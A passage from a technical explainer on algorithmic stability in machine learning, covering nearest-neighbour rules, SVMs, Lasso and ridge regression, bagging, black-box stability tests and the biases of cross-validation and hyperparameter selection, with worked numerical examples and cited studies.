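Turney, in *Theoretical Analyses of Cross-Validation Error and Voting in Instance-Based Learning*, calculates the size of this effect. He assumes that each recorded label is wrong with probability p and that the test set repeats the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. The rule returns a stored label, which disagrees with the fresh one if exactly one of them is wrong. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If 10% of labels are wrong, the error is 18%, compared with 10% for a predictor that knew the true labels. Real test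 inputs rarely repeat training inputs, but with enough data the nearest neighbour is usually close enough for the calculation to hold approximately.

For n = 50,000, removing one example changes the prediction at a new point with probability at most 0.00002, but replacing a training example raises the expected loss at that example by about 0.18.

A larger k reduces this dependence on the example itself. With an odd k, a training example's vote decides the prediction at its own input only if the other k − 1 neighbours tie. If all the neighbours have the same true label, replace-one stability is 2p(1 − p) times the probability of such a tie. The last two columns of the table use this formula and do not depend on n.

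| k | Limit on β at a fresh point, n = 50,000 | Change at a replaced training point, 10% wrong labels | Change at a replaced training point, coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.00006 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.00007 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 101 | 0.0003 | practically 0 | 0.04 |

With 10% wrong labels, the five-neighbour rule mislabels 9.8% of its training examples and 10.7% of fresh ones, so its training error is a good estimate of its risk. The rule is less stable when labels are coin flips, because ties are more common. The change at a training point is then about 1/√(2πk), which falls with more data only if k grows. If k is close to √n, this change falls as n^(−1/4), while the upper bound on the change at a fresh point falls as n^(−3/4).

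Voting can also make predictions less stable. Turney measures instability as the probability that a prediction changes when all the training labels are drawn again, a much larger disturbance than replacing one example. With 10% wrong labels and k = 1, this probability is 0.18. If all the neighbours have the same true label, it falls to 0.05 for k = 3 and 0.02 for k = 5. But if the true labels are split as evenly as possible, as they might be near the boundary between two classes, it rises to 0.28 for k = 3 and 0.35 for k = 5. A larger k therefore improves stability more when fewer inputs lie near a boundary.

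Sun (2015), in *Stability of machine learning algorithms*, weights the neighbours' votes with stability as an explicit aim. The risk of the resulting "stabilized nearest neighbor" classifier converges at the best possible worst-case rate. In Sun's experiments, the classifier was considerably more stable than existing ones and no less accurate.

An SVM with a narrow enough Gaussian kernel makes the same predictions as the single-nearest-neighbour rule. The kernel gives two inputs a similarity that falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. If even neighbouring training inputs have almost no similarity, each training example alone determines the score at its own input. At a fresh input, the nearest example contributes far more to the score than all the others, so the SVM predicts that example's label. If 10% of labels are wrong, this SVM matches every training label but gets about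 18% of fresh labels wrong, whatever λ is.

This is consistent with the SVM's uniform stability, which concerns the clipped loss rather than the share of wrong labels. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the score at each training input has the right sign but a size of only 0.005, so the clipped loss there is 0.995. Removing that example raises the loss to 1, a change of 0.005, which is the most the theorem allows. The high clipped training loss shows that the SVM has learned little, but a user who looks only at the share of misclassified training examples would miss this, because that share is zero.

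### Learners without a good rate

If λ is zero, the learner minimises only its training error, and the proof for SVMs no longer applies. Bousquet and Elisseeff argue that such learners cannot be stable in their sense, because their training error is usually far lower than their leave-one-out error. A stable learner has to accept a significant number of training errors, though ideally no more than label noise makes unavoidable. Minimising training error over a class of finite VC dimension can still be stable on average, as the majority vote on a biased coin shows.

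Regularisation alone does not guarantee stability, because the penalty also needs the right shape. The Lasso is a linear regression method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which have no curvature away from zero, whereas ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares. The Lasso's penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero, a property called sparsity. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that the Lasso's uniform stability can be as bad as its largest possible loss, however many training examples it has.

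Their proof uses duplicated features. In a simple case, two features and the label all equal 1 in every training example except the last. In the last example, the first feature and the label are 0, and the second feature is still 1. With that example included, the Lasso puts all its weight on the first feature and predicts the last label correctly. Without it, the two features are interchangeable, so the Lasso could equally well put all its weight on the second, and its prediction for the last example would then be close to 1 instead of 0.

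This construction relies on a tie between two solutions, but a better tie-breaking rule would not remove the jump. Making the second feature larger by an amount far smaller than 1/n would break the tie in its favour, and the jump would remain. Ridge regression avoids the jump by dividing the weight almost equally between the two features. The last example then shifts the weights by only about 1/n, but neither weight is zero. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) generalised the result and concluded that a learner cannot be both sparse and uniformly stable.

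A particular application may never have nearly identical features. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied the Lasso on data from a linear model with independent Gaussian features. They measured how much the loss at a fresh point changes when one training example is replaced, subtracted the change in risk, and took the mean square. If the penalty weight tends to zero relative to the average loss, this mean square falls faster than 1/n, so the typical change falls faster than 1/√n. The Lasso can therefore be stable on average over well-behaved data even though it fails in the worst case.

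Comparing how different methods treat a single weight helps to explain this. When the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, each method starts from the ordinary least-squares weight and shrinks it separately. Suppose that this weight moves from 1.01 to 0.99 after a small change in the data:

- Ridge regression that halves every weight moves from 0.505 to 0.495.
- The Lasso with a threshold of 1 subtracts 1 from the size of the weight and stops at zero, so it moves from 0.01 to 0.
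- Subset selection, which keeps only the largest weights and leaves them unshrunk, moves from 1.01 to 0 if its cut-off is 1.

Only subset selection turns the small change into a large one. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) used subset selection as his main example of an unstable method and ridge regression as his main example of a stable one. He also classed k-NN regression as stable, and decision trees and neural networks as unstable. He used an explicitly heuristic definition, under which a procedure is unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the predictors it produces. This definition has no rate β(n) and does not distinguish fresh points from training points, which is why k-NN can count as stable for Breiman while Turney calls its simplest version unstable.

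A decision tree predicts by applying a series of tests to the input, such as whether a patient is over 60. The training algorithm chooses the test that best separates the labels, splits the data by the result, and repeats the process within each part. If two tests are almost equally good at the top of the tree, removing one example can change which one the algorithm chooses. It then chooses all the later tests using different subsets of the data, so the rest of the tree may change too.

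Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, gives indirect experimental evidence that trees are unstable. He drew 50 new training sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, trained a tree on each, and let the 50 trees vote. On 11 data sets, the vote reduced the test error of a single tree by between 6% and 77%. On one simulated problem, it reduced the error from 29.1% to 19.3%, where the lowest possible error was 14%. Voting would not have helped if all 50 trees had made the same predictions, so they must have differed considerably. However, each new training set omits about 37% of the original examples on average, which is a far larger change than removing one. The experiments therefore show that trees are sensitive to their data, but they do not give a rate that can be compared with 1/(2λn) or k/n.

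## Are stable algorithms more stable in practice than their bounds say, and can anyone check?

The bounds of 1/(2λn) for an SVM and k/n for k-NN must hold for the worst-case data, so on most data the actual changes are smaller. Tennenholtz and colleagues remark that stable learners are often more stable in practice than their known rates imply. For SVMs and ridge regression, a user can calculate the difference between the bound and the actual change. For learners too complicated to analyse, the only option is experiments, which can rarely certify stability.

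### Most examples may have no effect on an SVM

The hinge loss is zero at any training example with yf(x) > 1. The other examples are the support vectors, although the usual definition also leaves out some with yf(x) = 1.

Removing an example that is not a support vector leaves the SVM unchanged. As before, f minimises the full objective F, and F′ is F without the loss at zᵢ.

1. Suppose that yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1. A small enough change to f keeps this value above 1, so the loss at zᵢ is zero for every function close to f.
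2. F and F′ are therefore equal near f, and f minimises F′ among nearby functions.
3. Because F′ is convex, a minimum among nearby functions is a minimum overall. The penalty on the squared norm makes it unique, so f′ = f.

Since f labels zᵢ correctly, zᵢ adds nothing to the leave-one-out error. Leave-one-out errors can therefore occur only at support vectors, so the leave-one-out error is at most the fraction of training examples that are support vectors. With 500 support vectors among 10,000 examples, it is at most 5%. The argument also holds for an SVM with a bias term, as long as retraining keeps the old bias when several values are equally good.

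This also tightens the stability bound. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, removing a support vector changes the score at any point by at most 0.005, and removing any other example changes nothing. If 5% of the examples are support vectors, removing a random example changes the score by at most 0.00025 on average, one-twentieth of the uniform bound.

However, nobody knows the number of support vectors before training, and it can be large. In the earlier example of an SVM with a very narrow kernel, every training example is a support vector, so the upper bound on the leave-one-out error is 100%, although the error itself is about 18%.

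### An exact formula for ridge regression

For ridge regression, one training run gives all n leave-one-out predictions. Let a be the prediction at xᵢ after training on all n examples, and a′ the prediction after training without zᵢ. Ridge predictions depend linearly on the labels, so raising yᵢ by 1 raises a by a fixed amount hᵢ, called the leverage. It equals hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹xᵢ, where the rows of X are the inputs.

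Now suppose we put zᵢ back with the label a′ instead of yᵢ. The predictor trained without zᵢ already fits this label exactly, so adding the example does not move the minimum, and the prediction at xᵢ stays at a′. By linearity, this prediction also equals a + hᵢ(a′ − yᵢ). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

yᵢ − a′ = (yᵢ − a)/(1 − hᵢ)

A small case has n = 100 examples, λ = 0.01 and two features. In 99 examples the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and 50 of these have the label 1 and 49 the label 0. In the last example the first feature is 0, the second is 1, and the label is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for ridge regression is 2/(λn) = 2 here.

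| Removed example | Leverage | Prediction with it | Prediction without it | Rise in its squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 50 with label 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| The last example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The limit is about 400 times too large for the ordinary example. A factor of 100 arises because the proof uses only the curvature of the penalty, which is 0.01, while the losses of the 99 similar examples raise the total curvature in their direction to 1. The other factor of four arises because the proof assumes predictions can miss their labels by 1, and here they miss by 0.5. The limit is less than three times too large for the last example, which has a feature to itself, so only the penalty determines that feature's weight once the example is removed. The average rise in loss over all 100 examples is 0.0125, and the last example accounts for 60% of it.

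Bounds can account for some of this variation. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) derives separate bounds for different examples and test inputs. For a linear model with the hinge loss, these bounds depend on the lengths of the input vectors. If nearly all inputs have length 0.1 and a few have length 1, the bound for a typical example and test input is about 100 times smaller than a uniform bound.

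### Measured changes

In *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, Liang and Barber (2023) measured how far predictions at new points move when examples are added to a training set of 500. They simulated regression data with 40 features and ran 1,000 trials for each of four learners: k-NN with k = 20, ridge regression with λ = 0.01, a decision tree, and a random forest, which averages many trees. They added up to 25 examples and compared the total change with the sum of the average changes from adding the examples one at a time.

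The total was only slightly smaller than the sum for k-NN. It was much smaller for the other three learners, so the effects of different examples on those learners must have partly cancelled. Liang and Barber's theoretical limits show a similar pattern. Adding 25 examples instead of one multiplies the limit by about 25 for k-NN, but only by five or six for ridge regression.

The limits are loose in this simulation. When one example is added, the k-NN limit on the average change in prediction is 0.02. This limit allows for two labels at opposite ends of the range from −5.1 to 5.1, but two simulated labels typically differ by about 0.5, so the real change should be nearer 0.001. The ridge regression limit is about 340,000, although no label exceeds 5.1.

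A learner can also become much more stable while its uniform limit changes much less. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) removed each training example in turn and recorded the change in the prediction at one new point. They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label, with 200 features and very weak regularisation. It was highly unstable with 500 examples but quite stable with 1,000, probably because 200 features can separate 500 examples almost perfectly but not 1,000. If κ² is set to 200, the typical squared length of an input, the limit on the change in the score falls only from 400 to 200, and neither value is informative. A decision tree trained on 500 examples was also highly unstable.

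Both groups used simulated data. Their measurements show that actual changes can differ greatly from the bounds, but they don't show how large the changes are for real data such as photographs or medical records.

### Can an experiment certify stability?

A user who had only the 99 similar examples from the ridge calculation would have measured tiny changes and would not have known that the only example with a particular feature could matter so much. Theory limits the effect of such an example on ridge regression, but its effect on a learner that nobody can analyse might be of any size.

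Kim and Barber (2022) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*. They call a learner (ε, δ)-stable at size n if removing one of n training examples changes the prediction at a new point by more than ε with probability at most δ. For example, k-NN regression satisfies this with ε = 0 and δ = k/n.

A black-box test has N labelled examples and may run the learner any number of times on any data sets, including resampled and simulated ones, but it cannot inspect the learner's code. Kim and Barber require the test to be valid without assumptions, meaning that for every learner and data distribution that are not (ε, δ)-stable, it wrongly certifies stability with probability at most α.

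Now take a learner that really is stable, and let δ* be its true probability of a change larger than ε. If unlabelled inputs are plentiful, the probability that the test certifies it, called the test's power, is at most

α((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(N/n)

Suppose α = δ = 0.1 and the learner's predictions never change by more than ε, so δ* = 0. With N = n, the power is at most 0.11, hardly better than certifying 10% of learners at random. With N = 10n, it is at most 0.29, and this upper bound reaches 1 only when N is about 22n. To certify a learner reliably at n = 50,000, a user would need about 1.1 million labelled examples. If δ* is 0.05, the power with that much data is still at most 0.33.

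The proof constructs an unstable learner that the test cannot distinguish from the stable one:

1. Pick a label value that the test will almost surely never try. One exists because there are infinitely many possible values.
2. Change the distribution so that this value occasionally appears, and change the learner so that its predictions shift by more than ε whenever the value appears among its n examples. The changed learner is unstable if a training set of size n avoids the value with probability just below (1 − δ)/(1 − δ*).
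3. All N examples avoid the value with about this probability raised to the power N/n. When they do, the test obtains the same results as for the original learner, so it is just as likely to certify the changed one.
4. A valid test certifies the changed learner with probability at most α. The original power multiplied by the probability in step 3 is therefore at most α, which gives the bound.

A simple test reaches this limit in many cases, and in those cases resampling the same data more cleverly cannot improve on it. The test splits the data into N/n separate batches, trains on each batch with and without one example, and counts how often the prediction at a fresh point changes by more than ε. Knowing that the learner always returns a linear function does not help much, because the training procedure may still be arbitrarily complicated.

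Kim and Barber's proof requires infinitely many possible labels or inputs, but many classification problems have only two labels, and computers store only finitely many values. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to finite sets of labels and inputs and to limited computation. If a test is limited to r training runs on n examples each, the bound holds with r in place of N/n, however much data there is. In the example above, a test limited to ten runs therefore has a power of at most 0.29.

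With limited data, a test can do better than the bound allows only if it can try a large share of the possible labels and inputs. In a two-class problem it can easily try both labels, but it usually can't try all inputs, since there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. To try a large share of them, a test would need far more than n images, although not all would need labels. Luo and Barber do not give a test that does better than the bound in this way.

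These theorems do not affect proofs of stability for SVMs, ridge regression and k-NN, because those proofs use knowledge of how the learner works. They also do not rule out testing a learner at a training size much smaller than the available data set. They limit only our ability to certify stability, and instability is easier to detect. If δ is 0.01, a stable learner fails a single trial of the simple test at most 1% of the time, so one large change is strong evidence against stability.

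Weaker goals may be achievable too. Kim and Barber suggest testing whether a learner is stable on the data already collected, when only one further example is random. Luo and Barber suggest studying partly understood learners, such as a simple regression on features from a complicated model. Both papers leave these questions open.

### Making a learner stable by averaging

Bagging can make a learner more stable even when we cannot certify that the learner is stable. The method, which Breiman used to improve decision trees, trains the learner on many random samples of the training set and averages the predictions. Soloff and colleagues proved that bagging guarantees a stated level of stability for any learner whose predictions lie between 0 and 1.

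Suppose that each subsample contains a share p of the n training examples, drawn without repeats, and that we average over all possible subsamples. Then for every training set and every input x, the share of training examples whose removal changes the averaged prediction at x by more than ε is at most

p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)ε²)

With n = 10,000, subsamples of half the data and ε = 0.05, at most 1% of the examples, or 100 of them, can each change the prediction at x by more than 0.05 when removed alone. This holds however unstable the base learner is.

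The guarantee holds because a single bounded quantity cannot depend strongly on each of many nearly independent choices. Removing example i has the same effect as averaging only over the subsamples that omit it. This changes the average by the covariance between the base learner's prediction and the presence of i in the subsample, divided by 1 − p. If the n examples enter the subsample independently, the squares of these covariances add up to at most p(1 − p) times the variance of the prediction, and that variance is at most 1/4. The squared changes therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)), so their average is at most p/(4n(1 − p)). Subsamples of fixed size introduce a slight dependence, which replaces n with n − 1.

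For p = 1/2, the root-mean-square change is at most 1/(2√(n − 1)), or 0.005 for 10,000 examples. This bound shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than the SVM's 1/n for a fixed λ. Soloff and colleagues also constructed a base learner for which bagging nearly reaches this bound, so without further assumptions only the constant could improve. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, generalised the result to other kinds of averaging and other changes to the data, such as adding random noise to protect against corrupted values. They note that a particular learner may be much more stable than its guarantee implies.

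The guarantee averages over removed examples, so a single example can still strongly affect the prediction at its own input. For example, if a base learner predicts 1 at its training inputs and 0 elsewhere, bagging with p = 1/2 gives a prediction of 0.5 at each training input, and removing that example lowers the prediction to 0. Bagging can therefore leave a large generalisation gap, and the leave-one-out error remains a better guide to the risk than the training error. Removing an example never changes a bagged prediction by more than p, so smaller subsamples reduce this effect, but they also give each base predictor less training data.

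In classification, the guarantee covers the average vote but not the final label, so a small change in the average, such as from 0.501 to 0.499, can still reverse the label.

Averaging over all possible subsamples is also impossible in practice, and averaging over only some of them adds random error. In the example above, Soloff and colleagues' formula requires about 4,800 training runs to guarantee that at most 2% of the examples change the prediction by more than 0.1. That is feasible for small decision trees but takes a huge amount of computation for large neural networks.

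## How can choosing a model on validation data overfit, and what does stability change?

A user can overfit when choosing a model even if no candidate has trained on the validation examples. Every validation score contains some chance error, so the lowest of many scores is low partly by luck. Stability helps with cross-validation because it keeps the models trained on different parts of the data close to the final model, but it does not reduce the chance error in the scores.

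### The best of many noisy scores

A model with a true error rate of 10% makes an average of 100 mistakes on 1,000 validation examples, but the number varies from one validation set to another. Its measured error rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, so results of 9% and 11% are both unsurprising.

Suppose a user compares 100 models, each with a true error of 10%, and the errors in their scores are independent. The lowest of 100 independent normal values lies on average 2.5 standard errors below the mean, so the selected model has a validation error of about 7.6%, 2.4 points below its true error. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 points for 10 models to 3.7 points for 10,000. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of validation examples, so with 10,000 examples the gap for the best of 100 models is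 only 0.75 points.

The score is misleading here, but the choice does no harm because all the models are equally good. If one of the 100 instead had a true error of 9%, it would score about 9%, but the lowest score among the other 99 would be about 7.6%, so the better model would be chosen only about 8% of the time. With 10,000 validation examples, it would be chosen about 79% of the time.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared ordinary tuning on a validation set with tuning every hyperparameter directly on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores significantly on every benchmark, but it barely changed the ranking of the models, and the paper reports no case in which it led to the wrong choice.

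Selecting among many models can produce a validation error far below the true error. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) cites an experiment with random labels, for which every classifier has a true error of 50%. Selecting among 100,000 candidates gave an average leave-one-out error of 16.8%.

Candidates' score errors are usually correlated, because all candidates are tested on the same validation examples. A validation set with unusually many easy images makes every candidate look better, but a shift they all share doesn't change which one is chosen. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance is specific to each candidate, so the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of 100 models looks 0.75 points too good instead of 2.4. For choosing between models, this correlation helps as much as having ten times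 the validation data.

If two models each have a 10% error rate and ρ = 0.9, exactly one of them is wrong on 1.8% of examples, compared with 18% if their mistakes were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar, and showed in theory and in experiments that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set for longer.

### What stability leaves unchanged

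The standard error √(R(1 − R)/m) depends only on a model's risk R and the validation set size m, not on β. Even a constant predictor, with β = 0, has a validation score as noisy as that of any other model with the same risk. This noise comes from the draw of the validation examples, while stability limits the effect of the training examples.

Even a stable learner, whose predictor changes little when one training example changes, can produce very different candidates under different settings. Cory-Wright and Gómez cite a sonar classification task in which leave-one-out cross-validation selected a nearest-neighbour classifier with a cross-validation error of 3% and a test error of 25%. The guarantees for the leave-one-out error of nearest-neighbour rules apply to a rule fixed in advance, not one chosen for its low leave-one-out error.

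### What cross-validation gains from stability

K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts, called folds. For each fold, it trains a model on the other folds and tests it on the one left out. The average loss is informative about the final model, which is trained on all n examples, only if leaving out a fold makes little difference.

With K = n, this is the leave-one-out error. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a short proof that its average squared distance from the final model's risk is at most

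M²/n + 6Mβ

if losses lie between 0 and M and β is the hypothesis stability. The proof has four steps:

1. Multiply out the squared difference. This gives the squared risk, minus twice the product of the risk and the leave-one-out error, plus the squared leave-one-out error.
2. Write each part as an expected product of two losses, each at an example that the predictor in question did not train on. In the squared leave-one-out error, n of the n² products multiply a loss by itself, and these add at most M²/n.
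3. Rename the examples, as in the replacement identity, so that all the products use the same two test points. The predictors in them then differ by only one or two training examples.
4. Swap these predictors for one another. The swaps change the total by at most 6Mβ, and everything else cancels.

For the single-nearest-neighbour rule, β is at most 1/n, so the bound under the 0–1 loss is 7/n. With 50,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is typically within 1.2 percentage points of the risk. The bound applies to this rule because the proof requires stability only at fresh points, where the rule is stable.

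Lei also gives an exponential version, which is suited to comparing many candidates. Like the 2002 bound on the generalisation gap, it relies on McDiarmid's inequality and requires the uniform stability parameter to fall faster than 1/√n.

Kearns and Ron used error stability to prove that, for learners that minimise training error over a class of VC dimension d, the leave-one-out error is not much worse than the training error as an estimate of risk. They called this a "sanity-check" bound because users expect the leave-one-out error to be a much better estimate. The bound includes a term of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, however stable the learner is, and they showed that some dependence on d is unavoidable in the worst case.

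They also stated a theorem that accurate leave-one-out estimates require error stability. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, report that this theorem is wrong. They construct a learner whose cross-validation error always equals its risk, even though omitting a fold changes the risk. But they prove that a similar form of stability is necessary if the risk varies little from one training set to another.

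Nachum and colleagues also split the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation into two main components, plus sampling noise and two correction terms. The first component is the squared difference between the average risk of the K models and the risk of the final model. The second is the covariance between the scores of different folds.

Predicting a fair coin by majority vote shows why the covariance matters. The risk of this rule is always one half. Suppose a sample of 100 tosses has exactly 50 ones and 50 zeros, which happens about 8% of the time. Leaving out any toss puts its outcome in the minority among the other 99, so every leave-one-out prediction is wrong and the estimated error is 100%. According to the paper's formula, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is 0.15 for leave-one-out and 0.07 for five-fold cross-validation, compared with 0.05 for a fresh test set of 100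 tosses.

Other learners need as many folds as possible. Suppose a learner can identify the correct rule from 95 examples but not from 80. With 100 examples, five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80 at a time, so it gives a high error even though the final model is correct. Leave-one-out trains on 99 and gives a low error. Nachum and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a class of linear rules, and conclude that no number of folds is best for all learners.

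Leaving out a whole fold can matter even for a uniformly stable learner. If β(n) = c/n, removing n/K examples one after another can change the loss by up to c ln(K/(K − 1)). For five folds this is 0.22c, however large n is. *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) shows that the error can come close to this limit. With 10,000 examples, c = 2 and losses of up to 10, there is a regularised regression problem for which the five-fold estimate misses the risk by at least 0.40 on average.

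To correct this bias, they compute the average loss of the final model on all n examples, subtract the corresponding average for the K models, and add the difference to the cross-validation error. They also prove a guarantee for selection. Suppose a user compares N learners with β(n) ≤ c/n and picks the one with the lowest corrected score. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, its risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

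12c/n + 6(4c + 2M)√(ln(N/δ)/n)

In experiments with SVMs on eight data sets, selecting λ by the corrected score gave a lower test loss than ordinary cross-validation in every comparison, although most of the differences were smaller than the reported standard deviations.

Stable candidates can still be hard to compare. Bayle and colleagues studied two Lassos with slightly different penalties on data from a linear model. Each Lasso alone is stable enough for cross-validation to give a valid confidence interval for its risk. But as n grows, the two predictors become more alike, and the sampling noise in the difference between their losses shrinks as 1/n. The error due to instability shrinks more slowly, so confidence intervals for the difference miss the true value far too often. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal models barely increases the risk, but the user may be too confident that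 one of them is better.

### Tuning can select unstable settings

The stability bound of 1/(2λn) for an SVM assumes the user fixes λ and the kernel in advance. Tuning them on data creates a different learner, which combines training with selection. If two settings have nearly equal scores, a single example can determine which is chosen, and the chosen one may have a very small λ.

The selection guarantee of Aghbalou and colleagues reflects this danger. For an SVM, c is 1/(2λ), so the smallest λ among the candidates determines the bound. With 100 candidates, a million examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the chosen model's excess risk is 0.07 if the smallest λ is 1, but a smallest λ of 0.01 raises it to 3.7, which is too large to be useful.

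Cawley and Talbot measured the damage from tuning for kernel ridge regression, whose stability also depends on λ and the kernel. In one experiment, they used artificial data with a lowest possible error of 12.4%, kept a single training set of 256 examples, and tuned λ and the kernel's width on 100 different validation sets of 64 examples each. Averaged over these sets, the validation error closely matched the true error. But the models chosen on individual sets ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. Cory-Wright and Gómez point to a case with a validation error of about 4% and a true error of about 20%. With 256 validation examples, the chosen settings were much closer to the best one. The training set never changed, so unstable training did not cause these differences.

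Cawley and Talbot then compared two kernels on 13 benchmark data sets, most of them with 100 splits into training and test data. One kernel has a single width for all features, and the other has a separate width for each feature. The first is a special case of the second, so with perfect tuning the second could never do worse. They tuned both kernels by minimising the leave-one-out squared error. The table gives the results for four data sets.

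| Data set | Training examples | Features | Leave-one-out squared error, one width | Leave-one-out squared error, separate widths | Test error, one width | Test error, separate widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| German | 700 | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

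Separate widths reduced the leave-one-out error on all four data sets but raised the test error on three. Across the 13 data sets, the single width was significantly better on most, and separate widths were significantly better only on the image data, which had the largest training set. On the heart data, separate widths raised the test error by 6.1 points, while three learning algorithms with a single width differed by at most 0.14 points. The choice between single and separate widths therefore mattered far more than the choice among these algorithms.

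In a third comparison, Cawley and Talbot tuned only two hyperparameters, either once on all the data before cross-validation or afresh within each fold. Tuning once made the error look lower on all 13 data sets, for example by 1.2 points on breast cancer data and 0.5 on thyroid data. Tuning within each fold, known as nested cross-validation, avoids this bias because the test fold's examples don't influence the settings.

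These data sets are small, and the overfitting was worst with many hyperparameters. The results show that a kernel method can overfit badly in model selection even though it is stable at any fixed, sufficiently large λ.

### Penalising instability during selection

Cawley and Talbot recommend the remedies used for ordinary overfitting, such as penalising extreme hyperparameter values, stopping the search early, averaging over several settings, or tuning fewer hyperparameters. Reducing the noise in the validation score also helps. When they scored each setting on five or fewer random splits of the data, kernel ridge regression did worse than two competing classifiers, but with more splits the three performed about equally well.

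Cory-Wright and Gómez instead add a penalty for instability to the cross-validation error. For each fold, they compare the final model with the model that omits the fold, and average the absolute change in loss over all n examples. The largest of these K averages is the setting's instability. They then select the setting with the lowest value of

cross-validation error + w × instability

An outer round of cross-validation chooses the weight w. It can choose w = 0, which gives ordinary cross-validation.

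Suppose the single-nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 20% on each of five folds. When one fold is left out, the examples in the other four are still their own nearest neighbours, so their loss stays at zero. The average loss on the missing fold rises from 0 to 0.2. The instability is therefore 0.2/5 = 0.04, and with w = 1 the rule scores 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. A smoother rule with a cross-validation error of 22% and an instability of 0.01 would be chosen instead because its score is lower, at 0.23.

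The penalty has some theoretical support. Cory-Wright and Gómez prove that, with high probability, every candidate's risk is at most its cross-validation error plus a term that grows with its instability and other terms that are the same for all candidates. So among candidates with equal cross-validation error, the most stable one has the lowest upper bound on its risk.

They tested the method on 13 real regression data sets, splitting each into training and test sets ten times. Compared with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, it reduced the squared test error by an average of 5.6% for sparse linear regression and 6.8% for decision trees. On the four data sets with more features than examples, the reductions were 10.7% and 12.3%. Results on individual data sets varied: for sparse regression, the error fell from 0.301 to 0.230 on one with 44 examples, but rose from 0.062 to 0.067 on one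 with 38.

The method also gave less optimistic error estimates. For sparse regression, the ordinary cross-validation error was on average 12.3% below the selected model's test error, whereas the new method's estimate was 5.8% above it. The new method took about 18 times as long for sparse regression and 42 times as long for trees. Averaging ordinary cross-validation over 20 random divisions into folds also took much longer, but it reduced the test error by only 3.1% for sparse regression and increased it by 2.7% for trees.

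Sparse regression and decision trees are unstable learners, so these gains may not carry over to SVMs or k-NN, which have less instability to penalise. Too much emphasis on stability can also increase error. Another rule in the comparison picked the setting with the most stable predictions among those at least as simple as the usual choice. It increased test error by 24.7% for sparse regression and 27.2% for trees.

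Cory-Wright and Gómez prove that, for ridge regression with a choice of two penalties, their method helps when the noise is strong relative to the signal and hurts when the noise is weak. In simulations, the method reduced test error by up to 6% on noisy data and increased it by up to 2% on cleaner data. Users do not know the noise level in advance, so they must choose w by the outer cross-validation, whose scores are also noisy.

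## What happens when validation examples are used for training?

Every method described so far keeps the examples used to score a model out of its training set. Tennenholtz and colleagues proposed adding some validation examples to the training set before choosing a model, while still scoring the candidates on the whole validation set. They were interested in "medium" sized data sets, which are large enough for a learner to work but small enough that reserving examples for validation makes the final model less accurate. The danger of training on validation examples is that a candidate may be chosen because it memorised examples that count towards its score.

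### Two ways to let validation examples in

A number p between 0 and 1 controls how much validation data enters training.

- **Presampling** takes place before training. Each validation example joins the training set with probability p, independently of the others. With m = 10,000 and p = 0.5, about 5,000 examples join and the learner never sees the rest.
- **Batch sampling** suits learners that train in many small steps, such as neural networks. Each step uses one batch of examples, which comes from the validation set with probability p and from the training set otherwise.

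At the same p, the two procedures use the validation images very differently. The 2018 network experiment had 40,000 training images, 15,000 validation images and 300 epochs. If an epoch is one pass over 40,000 images, the network processes 12 million images in all. At p = 0.05, 600,000 of these come from the validation set, so the network trains on each validation image about 40 times. With presampling at p = 0.05, it would instead train on 5% of the validation images 300 times each and never on the other 95%.

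Tennenholtz and colleagues treat batch sampling at p as comparable to presampling at p multiplied by n/m, so batch sampling at 0.05 corresponds to presampling at 0.13. This conversion matches the total number of times validation images appear in training, but not how those appearances are spread across the images. Presampling at 0.13 leaves 87% of the validation images unseen, whereas batch sampling at 0.05 leaves practically none unseen.

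### Validation stability

To say when this is safe, the 2018 paper defines a further notion of stability. Draw two examples v and v′ at random from the validation set, allowing both to be the same one. A learner is validation-stable with rate β_V(n, m) if

E[ℓ(A(S), v) − ℓ(A(S ∪ {v′}), v)] ≤ β_V(n, m)

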